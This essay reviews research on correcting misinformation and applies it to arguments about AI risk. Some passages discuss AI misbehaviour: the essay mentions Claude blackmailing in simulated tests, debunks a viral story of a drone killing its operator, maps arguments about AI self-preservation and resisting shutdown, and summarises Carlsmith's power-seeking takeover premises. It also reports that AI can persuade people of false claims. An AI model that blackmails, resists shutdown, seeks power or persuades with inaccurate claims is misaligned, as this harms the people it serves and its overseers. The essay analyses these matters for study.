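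This is good but not conclusive evidence that continued influence depends partly on the picture people form while reading, and that failed retrieval isn't the whole explanation. Hey and colleagues think it unlikely, but can't rule out, that people who learned about the sources late had forgotten them by the end. The credibility of the retraction's source also had an effect that their measure of people's understanding didn't account for, and the experiment used only one story.

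### Doubting the person who corrects

You can reasonably keep believing a claim after a correction if you doubt the source of the correction. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an AI company has covered up an accident, and the company denies it. If the company would always deny a false accusation and would deny a true one 90% of the time, your estimate should fall only to about 47%. Now suppose an independent investigator clears the company instead. If such investigators clear 90% of innocent companies and 10% of guilty ones, your estimate should fall to 10%.

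In *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to four short news reports. They asked 101 people how reliable the sources were and how likely each source was to make a mistake, then used the answers to calculate what people should believe. By their calculation, a retraction should lower trust in the sources but leave belief in the original claim above its starting level. One reason is that whoever makes the second report usually knows about the first, so the two aren't independent evidence.

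The participants did trust the sources less after a retraction, and their answers about the events showed continued influence. But when Madsen and colleagues asked directly how likely the claim was, people's estimates fell further than they should have under the model. The later journal version, *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (2020), found that very few participants updated their beliefs in the complicated way the model requires. So continued influence can be reasonable, but these results don't show that it usually comes from careful reasoning.

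These explanations are compatible. Someone might distrust a company's denial, have no other explanation for a strange event, and forget the denial a month later.

### How much influence remains on average

In 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracin and two co-authors published *Debunking*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of many studies on correcting claims after people have encountered them. It found that corrections had a large effect, which Chan and Albarracin (2025) give as d = 1.14 to 1.33.

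Walter and Tukachinsky's *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections didn't entirely eliminate the influence of false claims. The average persistence effect was a correlation of −0.05 (a d of about 0.1), which was only just statistically significant. More influence remained when people had seen the claim repeatedly, when it came from a credible source, or when the correction came late. All three conditions are common online, so the average may understate how much influence remains after correcting a claim that has already gone viral.

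### Does debunking science misinformation fail?

In June 2023 Chan and Albarracin published a meta-analysis of attempts to debunk false claims about scientific subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Its abstract reported that these attempts "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was d = 0.19, which wasn't statistically significant. After finding mistakes in how they had coded some results, they revised the average to d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26), based on 75 studies and 245 effect sizes.

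The psychologist Joe Simmons explains what is wrong with this average in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), a post on the research methods blog Data Colada. He asks readers to imagine a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. The diet achieved five pounds of weight loss and fell five pounds short of the goal. Averaging +5 and −5 gives zero, which would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

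Chan and Albarracin had similarly counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, then combined them. In the drone example, the correction effect of 1.2 and the persistence effect of −0.8 average to 0.2, although the correction removed more than half of the story's influence.

Simmons analysed the two kinds of result separately and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of −0.39, both clearly different from zero. The corrections partly worked. The combined figure was slightly positive largely because the data contained more correction effects than persistence effects.

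In October 2025, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They attributed the null result to "inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types".

Chan and Albarracin defended their method in a response to Simmons and in a reply in the journal. They say they use "debunking" to mean eliminating a false belief, not just reducing it. In their response to Simmons, they write that the average shouldn't be taken to mean that corrections have no success, "just that they do not fare well against the misinformation". Using a different statistical model from Simmons's, they put the correction effect at 0.39 and the persistence effect at −0.34, so the two sides hardly disagree about the two effects taken separately.

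Chan and Albarracin replied in the journal with practical reasons for combining correction and persistence. Only 28% of the experiments measured both, while 45% measured only correction and 27% only persistence. Combining them let the researchers use all the data to find out when corrections work better or worse, which was their main aim. This is a fair reason to put all the studies in one dataset, but it doesn't make the overall average meaningful.

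Chan and Albarracin looked for signs of publication bias, the tendency of some results to go unpublished. Small studies give scattered results, so a full set should include some unusually low and unusually high ones. Low results seemed to be missing from the correction effects, perhaps because researchers hadn't published corrections that failed. Results showing little persistence seemed to be missing from the persistence effects. When Chan and Albarracin combined the two sets, the gaps roughly balanced, and they took this as a sign that the combined figure was more valid.

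The bias is a good reason to suspect that the true correction effect is smaller than 0.39 or 0.48. By the same reasoning, the true persistence effect is also smaller than it looks. These opposite biases may cancel out in an average, but the average still mixes the correction effect with the persistence effect.

The combined effect also depends on the statistical method. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data and code, but the combined effect became statistically significant with some other methods.

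If the two separate averages came from the same experiments, they would imply that corrections removed slightly more than half of the false claims' influence (0.48 out of 0.87, or 0.39 out of 0.73). But most of the experiments measured only one of the effects, so this is a rough estimate at best. Simmons warns against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies differ so much and some of the effect sizes may be wrong.

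### Eighteen misreadings or six?

The two sides also disagree about how other researchers understood the result. Butler and colleagues judged that 18 of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin checked the same papers and counted six.

The difference is mostly about the word "debunking". Chan and Albarracin generally don't count a paper as a misreading if it says that debunking was ineffective, because the debunking effect, in their technical sense, was not significant. But most readers will take "debunking doesn't work" to mean that corrections don't reduce false beliefs, so the word is being used in two senses, even if nobody intended that.

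Six seems too low, given some of the quotations in Chan and Albarracin's own table. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek wrote in 2024 that debunking science misinformation was "on average, unsuccessful in reducing misperceptions". Chan and Albarracin don't count this claim, even though it is about reducing false beliefs and the meta-analysis's correction effect contradicts it. They also leave out a 2025 chapter that Albarracin co-wrote, which describes defensive processes that "make the effect of corrections negligible".

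Butler and colleagues' count involves judgement too, because some papers mention the result only in passing. Other researchers read the meta-analysis correctly. In 2023, for example, Prike and Ecker cited it as evidence that corrections are at least somewhat effective.

This dispute is an example of a late rebuttal. Simmons's post appeared two years after the original article, and Butler and colleagues replied four months after that. By then, many authors had already cited the result.

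### Can a correction make things worse?

Some early studies suggested that corrections could strengthen the beliefs they were meant to weaken, which researchers call the backfire effect. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published experiments in which people read mock news articles, including one about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who also read a correction believed more strongly that Iraq had such weapons than those who read no correction. This may be because people who feel challenged think of arguments for their view and end up more convinced.

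Researchers worried that corrections could backfire in a second way, by spreading belief in the false claim. A correction usually has to mention the claim, and people tend to find statements more believable when they have seen them before.

Later studies rarely found either kind of backfire. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and no correction backfired. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* reports that studies have also failed to reproduce backfire from repetition.

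The early result may have been partly luck. It appeared in one political group and on only some issues, and a researcher who compares enough groups on enough issues will find a few cases where belief happens to rise after a correction. People also answer inconsistently, so someone who rates the same claim twice will sometimes rate it higher the second time, with or without a correction in between. Large samples and a group that receives no correction make these chance results easier to recognize. Thinking of counterarguments also takes effort, and most people probably won't bother for a news article in an experiment.

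Backfire may still happen with particular people or messages, but it isn't a good general reason to leave a false claim unanswered.

A correction can leave much of a belief in place without backfiring. Chan and Albarracin write that a negative value of their combined measure would "signal a backfiring effect", but persistence alone can make the measure negative. Suppose a correction in the drone example had lowered belief only from 60 to 50. The correction effect would be 10 points and the persistence effect 40, so the combined measure would be negative even though the correction had helped. A backfire would have raised belief above 60.

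### From a warehouse to arguments about AI

None of these studies tested arguments about future AI, and most research on continued influence uses a small number of invented news stories. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports that researchers have also found the effect with real-world material. But the evidence is mixed when the false claim is about someone's character. *Did he or didn’t he?* suggests that such a claim may keep its influence only if it fits with what else people know about that person. In many of these experiments, participants read a list of unrelated facts about someone, so the false claim doesn't explain anything.

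If claims last because they explain something, some claims about AI should be harder to correct than others. The claim that AI companies talk about extinction to attract investment explains why executives would warn people about their own products, which is otherwise puzzling. A critic who only shows that the evidence for this claim is weak leaves those warnings unexplained. A wrong number in a survey explains much less, so people may find it easier to replace. This prediction comes from the warehouse experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it on claims about AI.

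Distrust probably matters more in debates about AI than in the warehouse story, where the students had no particular reason to suspect the police investigator. People who correct claims about AI often work for AI companies, or for organizations that campaign against those companies, so readers may reasonably discount what they say.

It is also harder to say what people *should* believe after a rebuttal. If the closet was empty, the paint and gas can't explain anything. But Claude's blackmail is still some evidence about how AI models behave, even though it happened in a simulated company, so someone who still worries about it may have understood the correction. A reader who learns that the off-switch argument fails may likewise have other reasons to think AI is safe.

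An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving one group an argument about AI, a second group the argument and a rebuttal, and a third group neither. If the second group still found the conclusion more plausible than the third did, the argument would have kept some influence. Hoes and Gilardi's study of headlines about extinction had groups like the first and third, but none that received a rebuttal. The experiment should also test more than whether people accept the argument, because someone may reject the off-switch argument when asked about it and still assume, when asked what to do about a dangerous system, that somebody can turn it off.

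## What makes a correction work

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London that an AI-controlled drone had killed its human operator in a simulation. He said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed the operator because orders to hold fire kept it from earning them. The story spread around the world. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment.

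The simplest correction is a bare denial:

> The US Air Force has never run a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator.

This is accurate and fits in a headline, but it doesn't explain why a colonel would say it had happened. Psychologists have tested many ways to improve on a denial, though mostly with invented events, vaccines or climate change. Corrections of real claims may also work less well than these experiments suggest. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research in which corrections were up to 60% less effective against real-world misinformation than against claims researchers had made up.

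### Giving people another explanation

In the warehouse experiments, students relied less on the paint and gas once they had read about arson. Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Displacing misinformation about events*, tested the same idea on political news with 1,000 Americans. Everyone read that Don Swensen, a fictional Alaska state senator, had resigned. One group read nothing more about why. A second read a hint that he was leaving because of a bribery investigation. A third also read his denial, along with a letter in which prosecutors said he wasn't under investigation. A fourth read all of this, and also that he was leaving to become a university president but couldn't announce it until the previous president stepped down.

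After some word puzzles, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that Swensen had taken bribes or done something else illegal.

| What participants read | Average rating, compared with people who read no hint |
|---|---|
| Hint of bribery | +0.78 |
| Hint, then a denial with a letter from prosecutors | +0.55 |
| Hint, denial and letter, then the university job | +0.06 |

The denial removed less than a third of the damage, even though good evidence supported it, while also mentioning the job removed nearly all of it. When Nyhan and Reifler weighted the answers to represent the US population, the advantage of mentioning the job over the denial alone shrank from 0.48 points to 0.36 but was still statistically significant.

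The hint still influenced people who knew about the job. On average, they thought it was "somewhat likely" that Swensen had resigned because of a bribery investigation. Later research has typically found the same pattern. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that an alternative explanation usually reduces the influence of a false claim but rarely eliminates it. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* says the usual advice is to choose an alternative that explains as much as the false claim did and is about as complex.

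### Explaining where the false claim came from

Explaining how a false claim arose, rather than what really caused an event, may not make a correction more effective. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022), Connor Desai and Reimers showed 365 Americans the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Participants read no correction, a plain correction, one that blamed the false report on an honest mistake, or one that blamed it on a lie. Those who read no correction mentioned the paint and gas about three times as often as those who read one. Connor Desai and Reimers found no evidence that either explanation worked better than the plain correction.

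Connor Desai and Reimers got the same result in a second experiment with 158 people, half of whom read about a van crash and a false claim that the driver had been drinking. But all three corrections worked much better for the crash than for the fire. People who read about the crash without a correction mentioned the false claim 11 to 19 times as often as people who read a correction. For the fire, the ratio was only about two to three and a half. These ratios are rough because each group had only about 20 people, but they suggest that a correction's success can depend more on the story than on the wording of the correction. The researchers don't know why the corrections worked better for the crash.

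### Long or short

The 2017 meta-analysis *Debunking* found that more detailed corrections had larger effects. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of its co-authors, called brief explanations "largely ineffective" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also says that debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong.

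Oddly, the meta-analysis found that detailed corrections had larger persistence effects as well as larger correction effects, meaning that they removed more of the false belief but more of it also remained. These comparisons are between different studies, though, and researchers may have written longer corrections for more convincing claims. Suppose a convincing claim raises belief by 60 points and a long correction removes 35, leaving 25. A weaker claim raises belief by 30 points and a short correction removes 15, leaving 15. Both effects are larger for the long correction, although its length didn't cause any belief to persist. Alternatively, long corrections may make people think more about the false claim, and the correlations can't show which explanation is right.

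One experiment found that longer corrections worked no better than a short one. Lithander and colleagues gave some people only a false belief and the words "This statement is false", according to *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of attempts to correct false beliefs about the brain. Others also got an explanation of about 56 words, with or without a picture. All three versions reduced belief by similar amounts, and the effects lasted equally well over the following month. The review calls this result "highly puzzling".

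It is less puzzling if detail helps mainly by filling a gap, as the arson did in the warehouse story, because giving up a false belief about the brain may leave no gap to fill. This is a guess, but it suggests that critics who want a short correction that many people will read should keep only the details that answer the question a denial would leave open.

### The order of fact and myth

Some people advise critics to state the true fact first so that it makes the stronger impression. Others prefer to start with the false claim so that readers know what is being corrected. Still others would leave the false claim out, because repeating it might make it more familiar. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) tested this advice in four experiments, reported in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

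| Participants | Topic | Did the order matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 588 Americans | Climate change | Only for one of three measures, where fact first did better |
| 1,002 students on an online course | Climate change | No |
| 99 online workers | Brain, alcohol, animals, hypnotism, flu | No |
| 197 university students, tested one or three weeks later | Same five topics | Myth first did slightly better |

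The exception in the first experiment was fairly large. The fact was that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. People who read it first estimated the figure at 89%, while those who read the myth first estimated 77%. But this was a single question, and the later experiments didn't show a similar advantage. Leaving the myth out made no consistent difference either.

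A correction may even work better when it mentions the myth. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a false claim had less influence when the correction explicitly reminded readers of it. The reminder may help readers notice the conflict between the old and new information.

In the fourth experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, students who had read only corrections of myths were later less likely to believe true statements on the same topic than students who had read nothing about it. The researchers suspect that their testing method caused this. If it happens elsewhere, a critic who lists only false stories about dangerous AI could make readers doubt the true ones.

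### Who makes the correction

A correction works better when people trust its source. In a 2013 study, Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci tested the effects of a source's expertise and trustworthiness separately. Corrections from trustworthy people reduced reliance on a false claim, but expertise alone didn't help much. This is awkward for AI companies, whose engineers often know the most about an incident but have an obvious reason to play it down.

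Tone seems to have little effect on how well a correction persuades. APA reports that corrections worked equally well whether they were rude, neutral or affirming, and whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or another user. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* found much the same for rebuttals on social media. But these studies are about persuasion, and rudeness can do other damage, such as driving people out of a discussion.

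### Timing and repetition

Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed 2,683 people true and false headlines (*Timing matters when correcting fake news*, 2021). Some people saw a "true" or "false" label before each headline, some alongside it, and others immediately afterwards. A week later, they judged the headlines without labels. Labels shown afterwards reduced mistakes by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for labels shown alongside and 5.7% for labels shown beforehand. People may remember the answer better when they have already formed an opinion about the headline. But the labels shown afterwards appeared within seconds, so the result doesn't mean that critics should wait.

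Corrections also wear off. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' last experiment, students believed the corrected myths more after three weeks than after one, though still less than uncorrected myths. *COVID-19 myth-busting* similarly found that every format reduced agreement with myths about the disease, but that agreement then partly recovered.

Repeating a correction can help, but repetition has limits. In 2011 Ullrich Ecker and colleagues varied how often people read a false claim and how often they read its retraction. Repeating the retraction helped when people had read the claim several times, but even repeated retractions did not eliminate the influence of a claim they had read only once.

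### Answering the content or exposing the technique

Critics also have to decide which part of an argument to answer. If someone says a vaccine is unacceptable because it isn't 100% safe, a critic can reply with evidence of its safety, which is a topic rebuttal. Or the critic can point out that the argument sets an impossible standard, since no medical product is 100% safe. This is a technique rebuttal, which exposes the misleading method. Other common misleading techniques include citing fake experts, selecting only favourable evidence, using false logic and alleging a conspiracy.

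In 2019, the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments comparing the two, five about vaccination and one about climate change, with 1,773 participants in total. Participants heard or read a discussion in which someone rejected the scientific evidence. Either nobody replied, or an advocate for science used a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal or both. The researchers measured participants' attitudes towards getting vaccinated or acting on climate change, and their intention to do so, before and after the discussion. The table gives the benefit of each kind of reply as an effect size, which can be read like d.

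| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| An advocate replied, compared with silence | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with none | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with none | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both kinds together, compared with one | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

Not responding was the worst option, and neither kind of rebuttal was clearly better than the other. Combining the two had no clear benefit, although a modest benefit for attitudes is possible (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.32). The largest experiment, which included more than half of all participants, found no benefit from combining them.

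Schmid and Betsch found no sign that rebuttals backfired, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. When nobody replied, the discussion influenced these people and American conservatives most, and rebuttals seemed to help them most. But even with a reply, people usually ended the discussion with less favourable attitudes than they had started with, so refusing to take part is better if it would cancel the debate. Schmid and Betsch measured these effects immediately after the discussion, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts.

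Technique rebuttals require less preparation because the same few techniques appear in arguments about many subjects. For example, "Nobody can describe exactly how AI would cause extinction, so we can ignore the risk" sets an impossible standard, and so does "Nobody can prove that this chatbot is harmless, so releasing it is reckless." The experimental results may not transfer well to these arguments, though, because the advocate in the experiments could appeal to a strong scientific consensus on vaccine safety. Experts disagree widely about existential risk from AI, so a critic can show that an argument uses a bad technique without being able to say what the right answer is.

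### Prebunking

Prebunking is meant to prepare people for a false claim before they meet it. Its best-known form is inoculation, named after vaccination. People first get a warning that someone may try to mislead them, then a weak example of the misleading argument with a refutation. Some versions use a text or video, and others are games in which players play someone who spreads misinformation.

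*Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 80 experiments on inoculation and other kinds of media literacy training. Most of the training made people better at detecting misinformation, but its effects on their attitudes were less consistent. Misinformation can keep influencing people after they learn it is false (the continued influence effect), so a test of detection may overstate how well they are protected.

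Some evidence suggests that inoculation also reduces continued influence. *Vaccination against misinformation* found that people who had been inoculated relied less on a false claim after a retraction, at least when the retraction came from a credible source.

The protection can fade within two months. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) had people play either *Bad News*, a game about producing fake news, or Tetris. The *Bad News* players rated misleading headlines as less reliable. In one experiment, with 151 participants and regular tests, this effect lasted at least three months. In another, with 194 participants and no tests in between, it was no longer significant after two months. The regular tests probably worked as practice, so people who play the game once and never think about it again are unlikely to stay protected.

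Such games may just make people more suspicious. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies in 2023, they found that players had become more likely to call *any* headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A similar game about AI could lead people to dismiss a real accident as hype.

### Conversations with an AI

Someone writing a correction has to guess why readers believe the false claim, but in a conversation the critic can ask. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used a language model to do this with 2,190 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory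 fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief changed much less in a control group that talked to the model about an unrelated topic. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

Follow-up experiments suggest that people changed their minds because of the evidence, not because the model was polite or because they think of computers as neutral. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers found that the effect disappeared when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. In another 2025 study, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

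*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In text conversations lasting about 14 minutes, each tried to convince British participants to support a policy. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win bonuses. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters raised participants' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI raised it by about 13.

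AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to short messages at human speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The experiment doesn't show whether making fewer claims caused this, because the messages were also shorter and slower.

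These were arguments about policy, not corrections of false beliefs, and most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Costello and colleagues found much less fading, but they waited only two months and studied a different kind of belief.

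### The same methods can spread false claims

These methods could work just as well for someone who is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that AI can also persuade people to *adopt* conspiracy theories. In their own experiments, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

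*Just the facts* shows that people respond to evidence, but they may respond the same way to something that only looks like evidence. A chatbot that answers someone's doubts about AI risk with 37 claims could make them better informed or badly misinformed, and they may not be able to tell which.

The objection applies to simpler methods too. Participants had no way to check Swensen's university job, so it would have cleared his name just as well if he had invented it. Someone could also inoculate people against accurate warnings about AI by telling them in advance that "doomers" will try to scare them. A persuasive correction can still be wrong, so someone has to check the facts separately. That is easier with a short written correction than with thousands of private conversations.

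### Rewriting the drone correction

Here is a longer correction of the drone story:

The US Air Force never ran a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator, though you may have read that it did. The story came from a May 2023 talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of the Air Force's AI testing. He described the killing as something that had happened in a test, but later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment about a drone that earns points for hitting targets. Hamilton still considers the outcome plausible. The story isn't an example of an AI system exploiting a badly designed goal, though that does sometimes happen.

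The most important change is the explanation of Hamilton's talk. Nyhan and Reifler's result supports it, because a bare denial leaves a real talk unexplained, just as Swensen's denial left his resignation unexplained. Readers could then conclude that the Air Force is covering something up. But the change could also be seen as explaining how a false claim arose from a mistake, and that kind of explanation added nothing in Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments. Which result applies depends on what puzzles readers. The explanation should help those who mainly wonder why a colonel would say such a thing, but it may do no better than the denial for those who never heard about the colonel and just remember a killer drone.

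The correction begins by repeating the false story, since reminding readers of it seems to help, and it makes little difference whether the story comes before or after the correction. It relies on Hamilton's own account as well as the Air Force's denial, because Guillory and Geraci found that a source's trustworthiness matters more than its expertise. Hamilton isn't independent of the Air Force, but he also said the story was plausible, which someone trying to suppress it would be unlikely to do.

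The correction ends with what remains true about AI systems. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' finding about true statements gives some support for including this, as does the simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles. Without it, readers might conclude that the danger Hamilton described is imaginary too.

The correction leaves out a technique rebuttal, such as a warning about people who present hypothetical events as test results, because Schmid and Betsch found no clear benefit from combining the two kinds of rebuttal. It is also long enough at about 100 words. Anyone who publishes it should expect some of its effect to wear off within weeks and repost it when the story recirculates.

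## Mapping an argument to find the step that fails

The drone story was a single false claim, so a critic only had to say what really happened. An argument has several parts, and a critic who disputes the wrong part won't refute the argument. An argument map is a diagram showing which premises support a conclusion and which step each objection applies to. Drawing one helps a critic find the weak part before writing a reply.

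One common argument against worrying about AI is that AI systems are designed, not evolved, so they will have no drive to preserve themselves. Mapping this argument takes five steps.

1. **Find the conclusion.** It follows the word "so": AI systems will have no drive to preserve themselves.
2. **List the stated premises.** There is only one, that AI systems are designed and not evolved.
3. **Add the implicit premises.** The stated premise doesn't mention drives, so something has to connect it to the conclusion. "Only evolution produces such a drive" would do it, but this is too easy to refute, since an engineer could build one in on purpose. It is more charitable to assume that the drive comes only from evolution or from a designer who wants it, and that designers won't want it.
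4. **Separate premises that work together from independent reasons.** Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, group claims into one reason when each has to be plausible for the others to support the conclusion. All three premises here belong to one reason, so refuting any of them defeats it. If the speaker added that today's chatbots let us switch them off, that would be a second reason, and a critic would have to answer it separately.
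5. **Attach each objection to the exact step it attacks.**

The result looks like this:

- **Conclusion:** AI systems will have no drive to preserve themselves.
  - **Premise 1 (stated):** People design AI systems, and evolution doesn't produce them.
    - **Objection:** Developers choose what to reward in training, but not the goals that training produces.
      - **Reply:** They still don't have to reward survival, as natural selection does.
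  - **Premise 2 (implicit):** A drive for self-preservation comes only from evolution or from a designer who wants it.
    - **Objection:** A system that plans towards a goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it usually can't reach the goal after a shutdown.
      - **Reply:** Having a reason to do something doesn't mean doing it. The system's other goals may outweigh this one.
    - **Objection:** A language model can pick up self-preserving behaviour from the text it learns from.
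      - **Reply:** Developers can train the behaviour away.
  - **Premise 3 (implicit):** Designers won't want it.
    - **Objection:** An army might want a drone that protects itself.
      - **Reply:** That would apply to a few systems, not to AI in general.

### Where the self-preservation argument fails

Many critics would attack premise 1 first because it is the only one they can see. They could argue at length about whether training resembles evolution, and the speaker could concede half their points without giving up the conclusion. The objection to premise 3 shows only that the premise has exceptions.

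Premise 2 is the weak step because self-preservation could come from something other than evolution or a designer's wish. Instrumental convergence would be a third source, and imitation may be a fourth, if Anthropic is right that Claude's blackmail in simulations came from internet text about evil AI.

The best reply for the other side is Thorstad's point that something can be useful for many goals without an agent pursuing it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he also raises five challenges to recent attempts to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power. His point weakens the opposite argument, that AI systems *will* try to preserve themselves, but it can't establish premise 2, which says that such a drive has no other sources. The speaker could make the weaker claim that "AI systems won't necessarily have a drive to preserve themselves", which is much easier to defend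 but much less reassuring.

Mapping the argument also makes it easier to notice that the word "drive" is ambiguous. If it means a felt urge, like an animal's fear of death, premise 2 becomes more plausible. But then the conclusion has little bearing on safety, because a system could resist shutdown without feeling anything. To connect the two, the speaker would have to add the premise that only a felt urge could make a system resist, and the objection about planning would apply to that premise instead.

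### Which arguments survive the objections

Long exchanges are hard to follow because people attack the replies too. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a formal method for working out which arguments survive. It ignores what the arguments say and considers only which ones attack which. In its most cautious version, the procedure is:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
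2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Remove the rejected arguments and repeat until nothing changes.

The dispute about Apple's puzzles contains a simple example:

- **A:** Reasoning models fail the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, so they can't reliably carry out long procedures.
- **B:** The models only failed because they ran out of room to write down the moves.
- **C:** Eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, far less than the limit.

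Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so we accept it and reject B. B was the only argument against A, so we accept A as well. A reader who sees only A and B will follow the same procedure but accept B and reject A, reaching the wrong conclusion through correct reasoning.

Suppose that 30% of A's readers also read B, and that one in ten of those also reads C. If everyone follows the procedure, 27% of A's readers reject A because of an objection that someone has already answered.

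New arguments can change the outcome again. Lawsen's revised claim, that the models had chosen to stop, was a new objection to A, so A was defeated again until the Apple team answered him.

In this framework, one unanswered objection is enough to defeat an argument, and answered objections do no damage however many there are. Real readers may well be more impressed by a hundred answered objections than by one unanswered one. The procedure can also end without a winner. For example, sceptics and worried researchers each argue that the burden of proof lies with the other side. If each argument attacks the other, neither is free of attackers, so the cautious procedure accepts neither. Dung also defined more permissive versions, which let a reader accept either argument but not both.

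People have to judge whether each attack is sound before they calculate anything, because the framework has no test for this. If somebody adds "B is wrong because its author works for an AI company" and draws an arrow from it to B, that attack counts the same as any other.

### What happens when premises are uncertain

Accepting or rejecting a premise outright is too crude for most claims about the future. If an argument needs five independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So an argument can consist entirely of likely premises and still probably contain a false one.

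That calculation assumes the premises are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the chance of the others. In general, we multiply the chance of the first premise by the chance of the second *given the first*, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. The table compares three cases in which each premise, considered alone, has an 80% chance of being true.

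| How the premises are related | Calculation | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| Each later premise has a 95% chance once the earlier ones hold | 0.8 × 0.95⁴ | 65% |
| All true or all false together | 0.8 | 80% |

The conclusion can also be true for some other reason, even if a premise fails. Assuming that the conclusion follows from the premises:

chance of the conclusion = chance that all the premises hold + (chance that they don't all hold × chance that the conclusion is true anyway)

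If five independent premises have a 33% chance of all being true, and the conclusion has a 20% chance of being true even if one or more of them is false, then the conclusion has a 33% + 67% × 20%, or about 46%, chance of being true. Someone who stops at 33% has mistaken the chance that the argument is sound for the chance that its conclusion is true.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to do this for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report by Joe Carlsmith, who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. The table paraphrases his premises, which all concern what happens by 2070.

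| Premise | Chance if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
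| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Breaking the argument into steps lets readers see the reason for each number. For example, Carlsmith gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control. He expects smaller accidents to come first, so premise 4 holds only if people fail to respond to them adequately.

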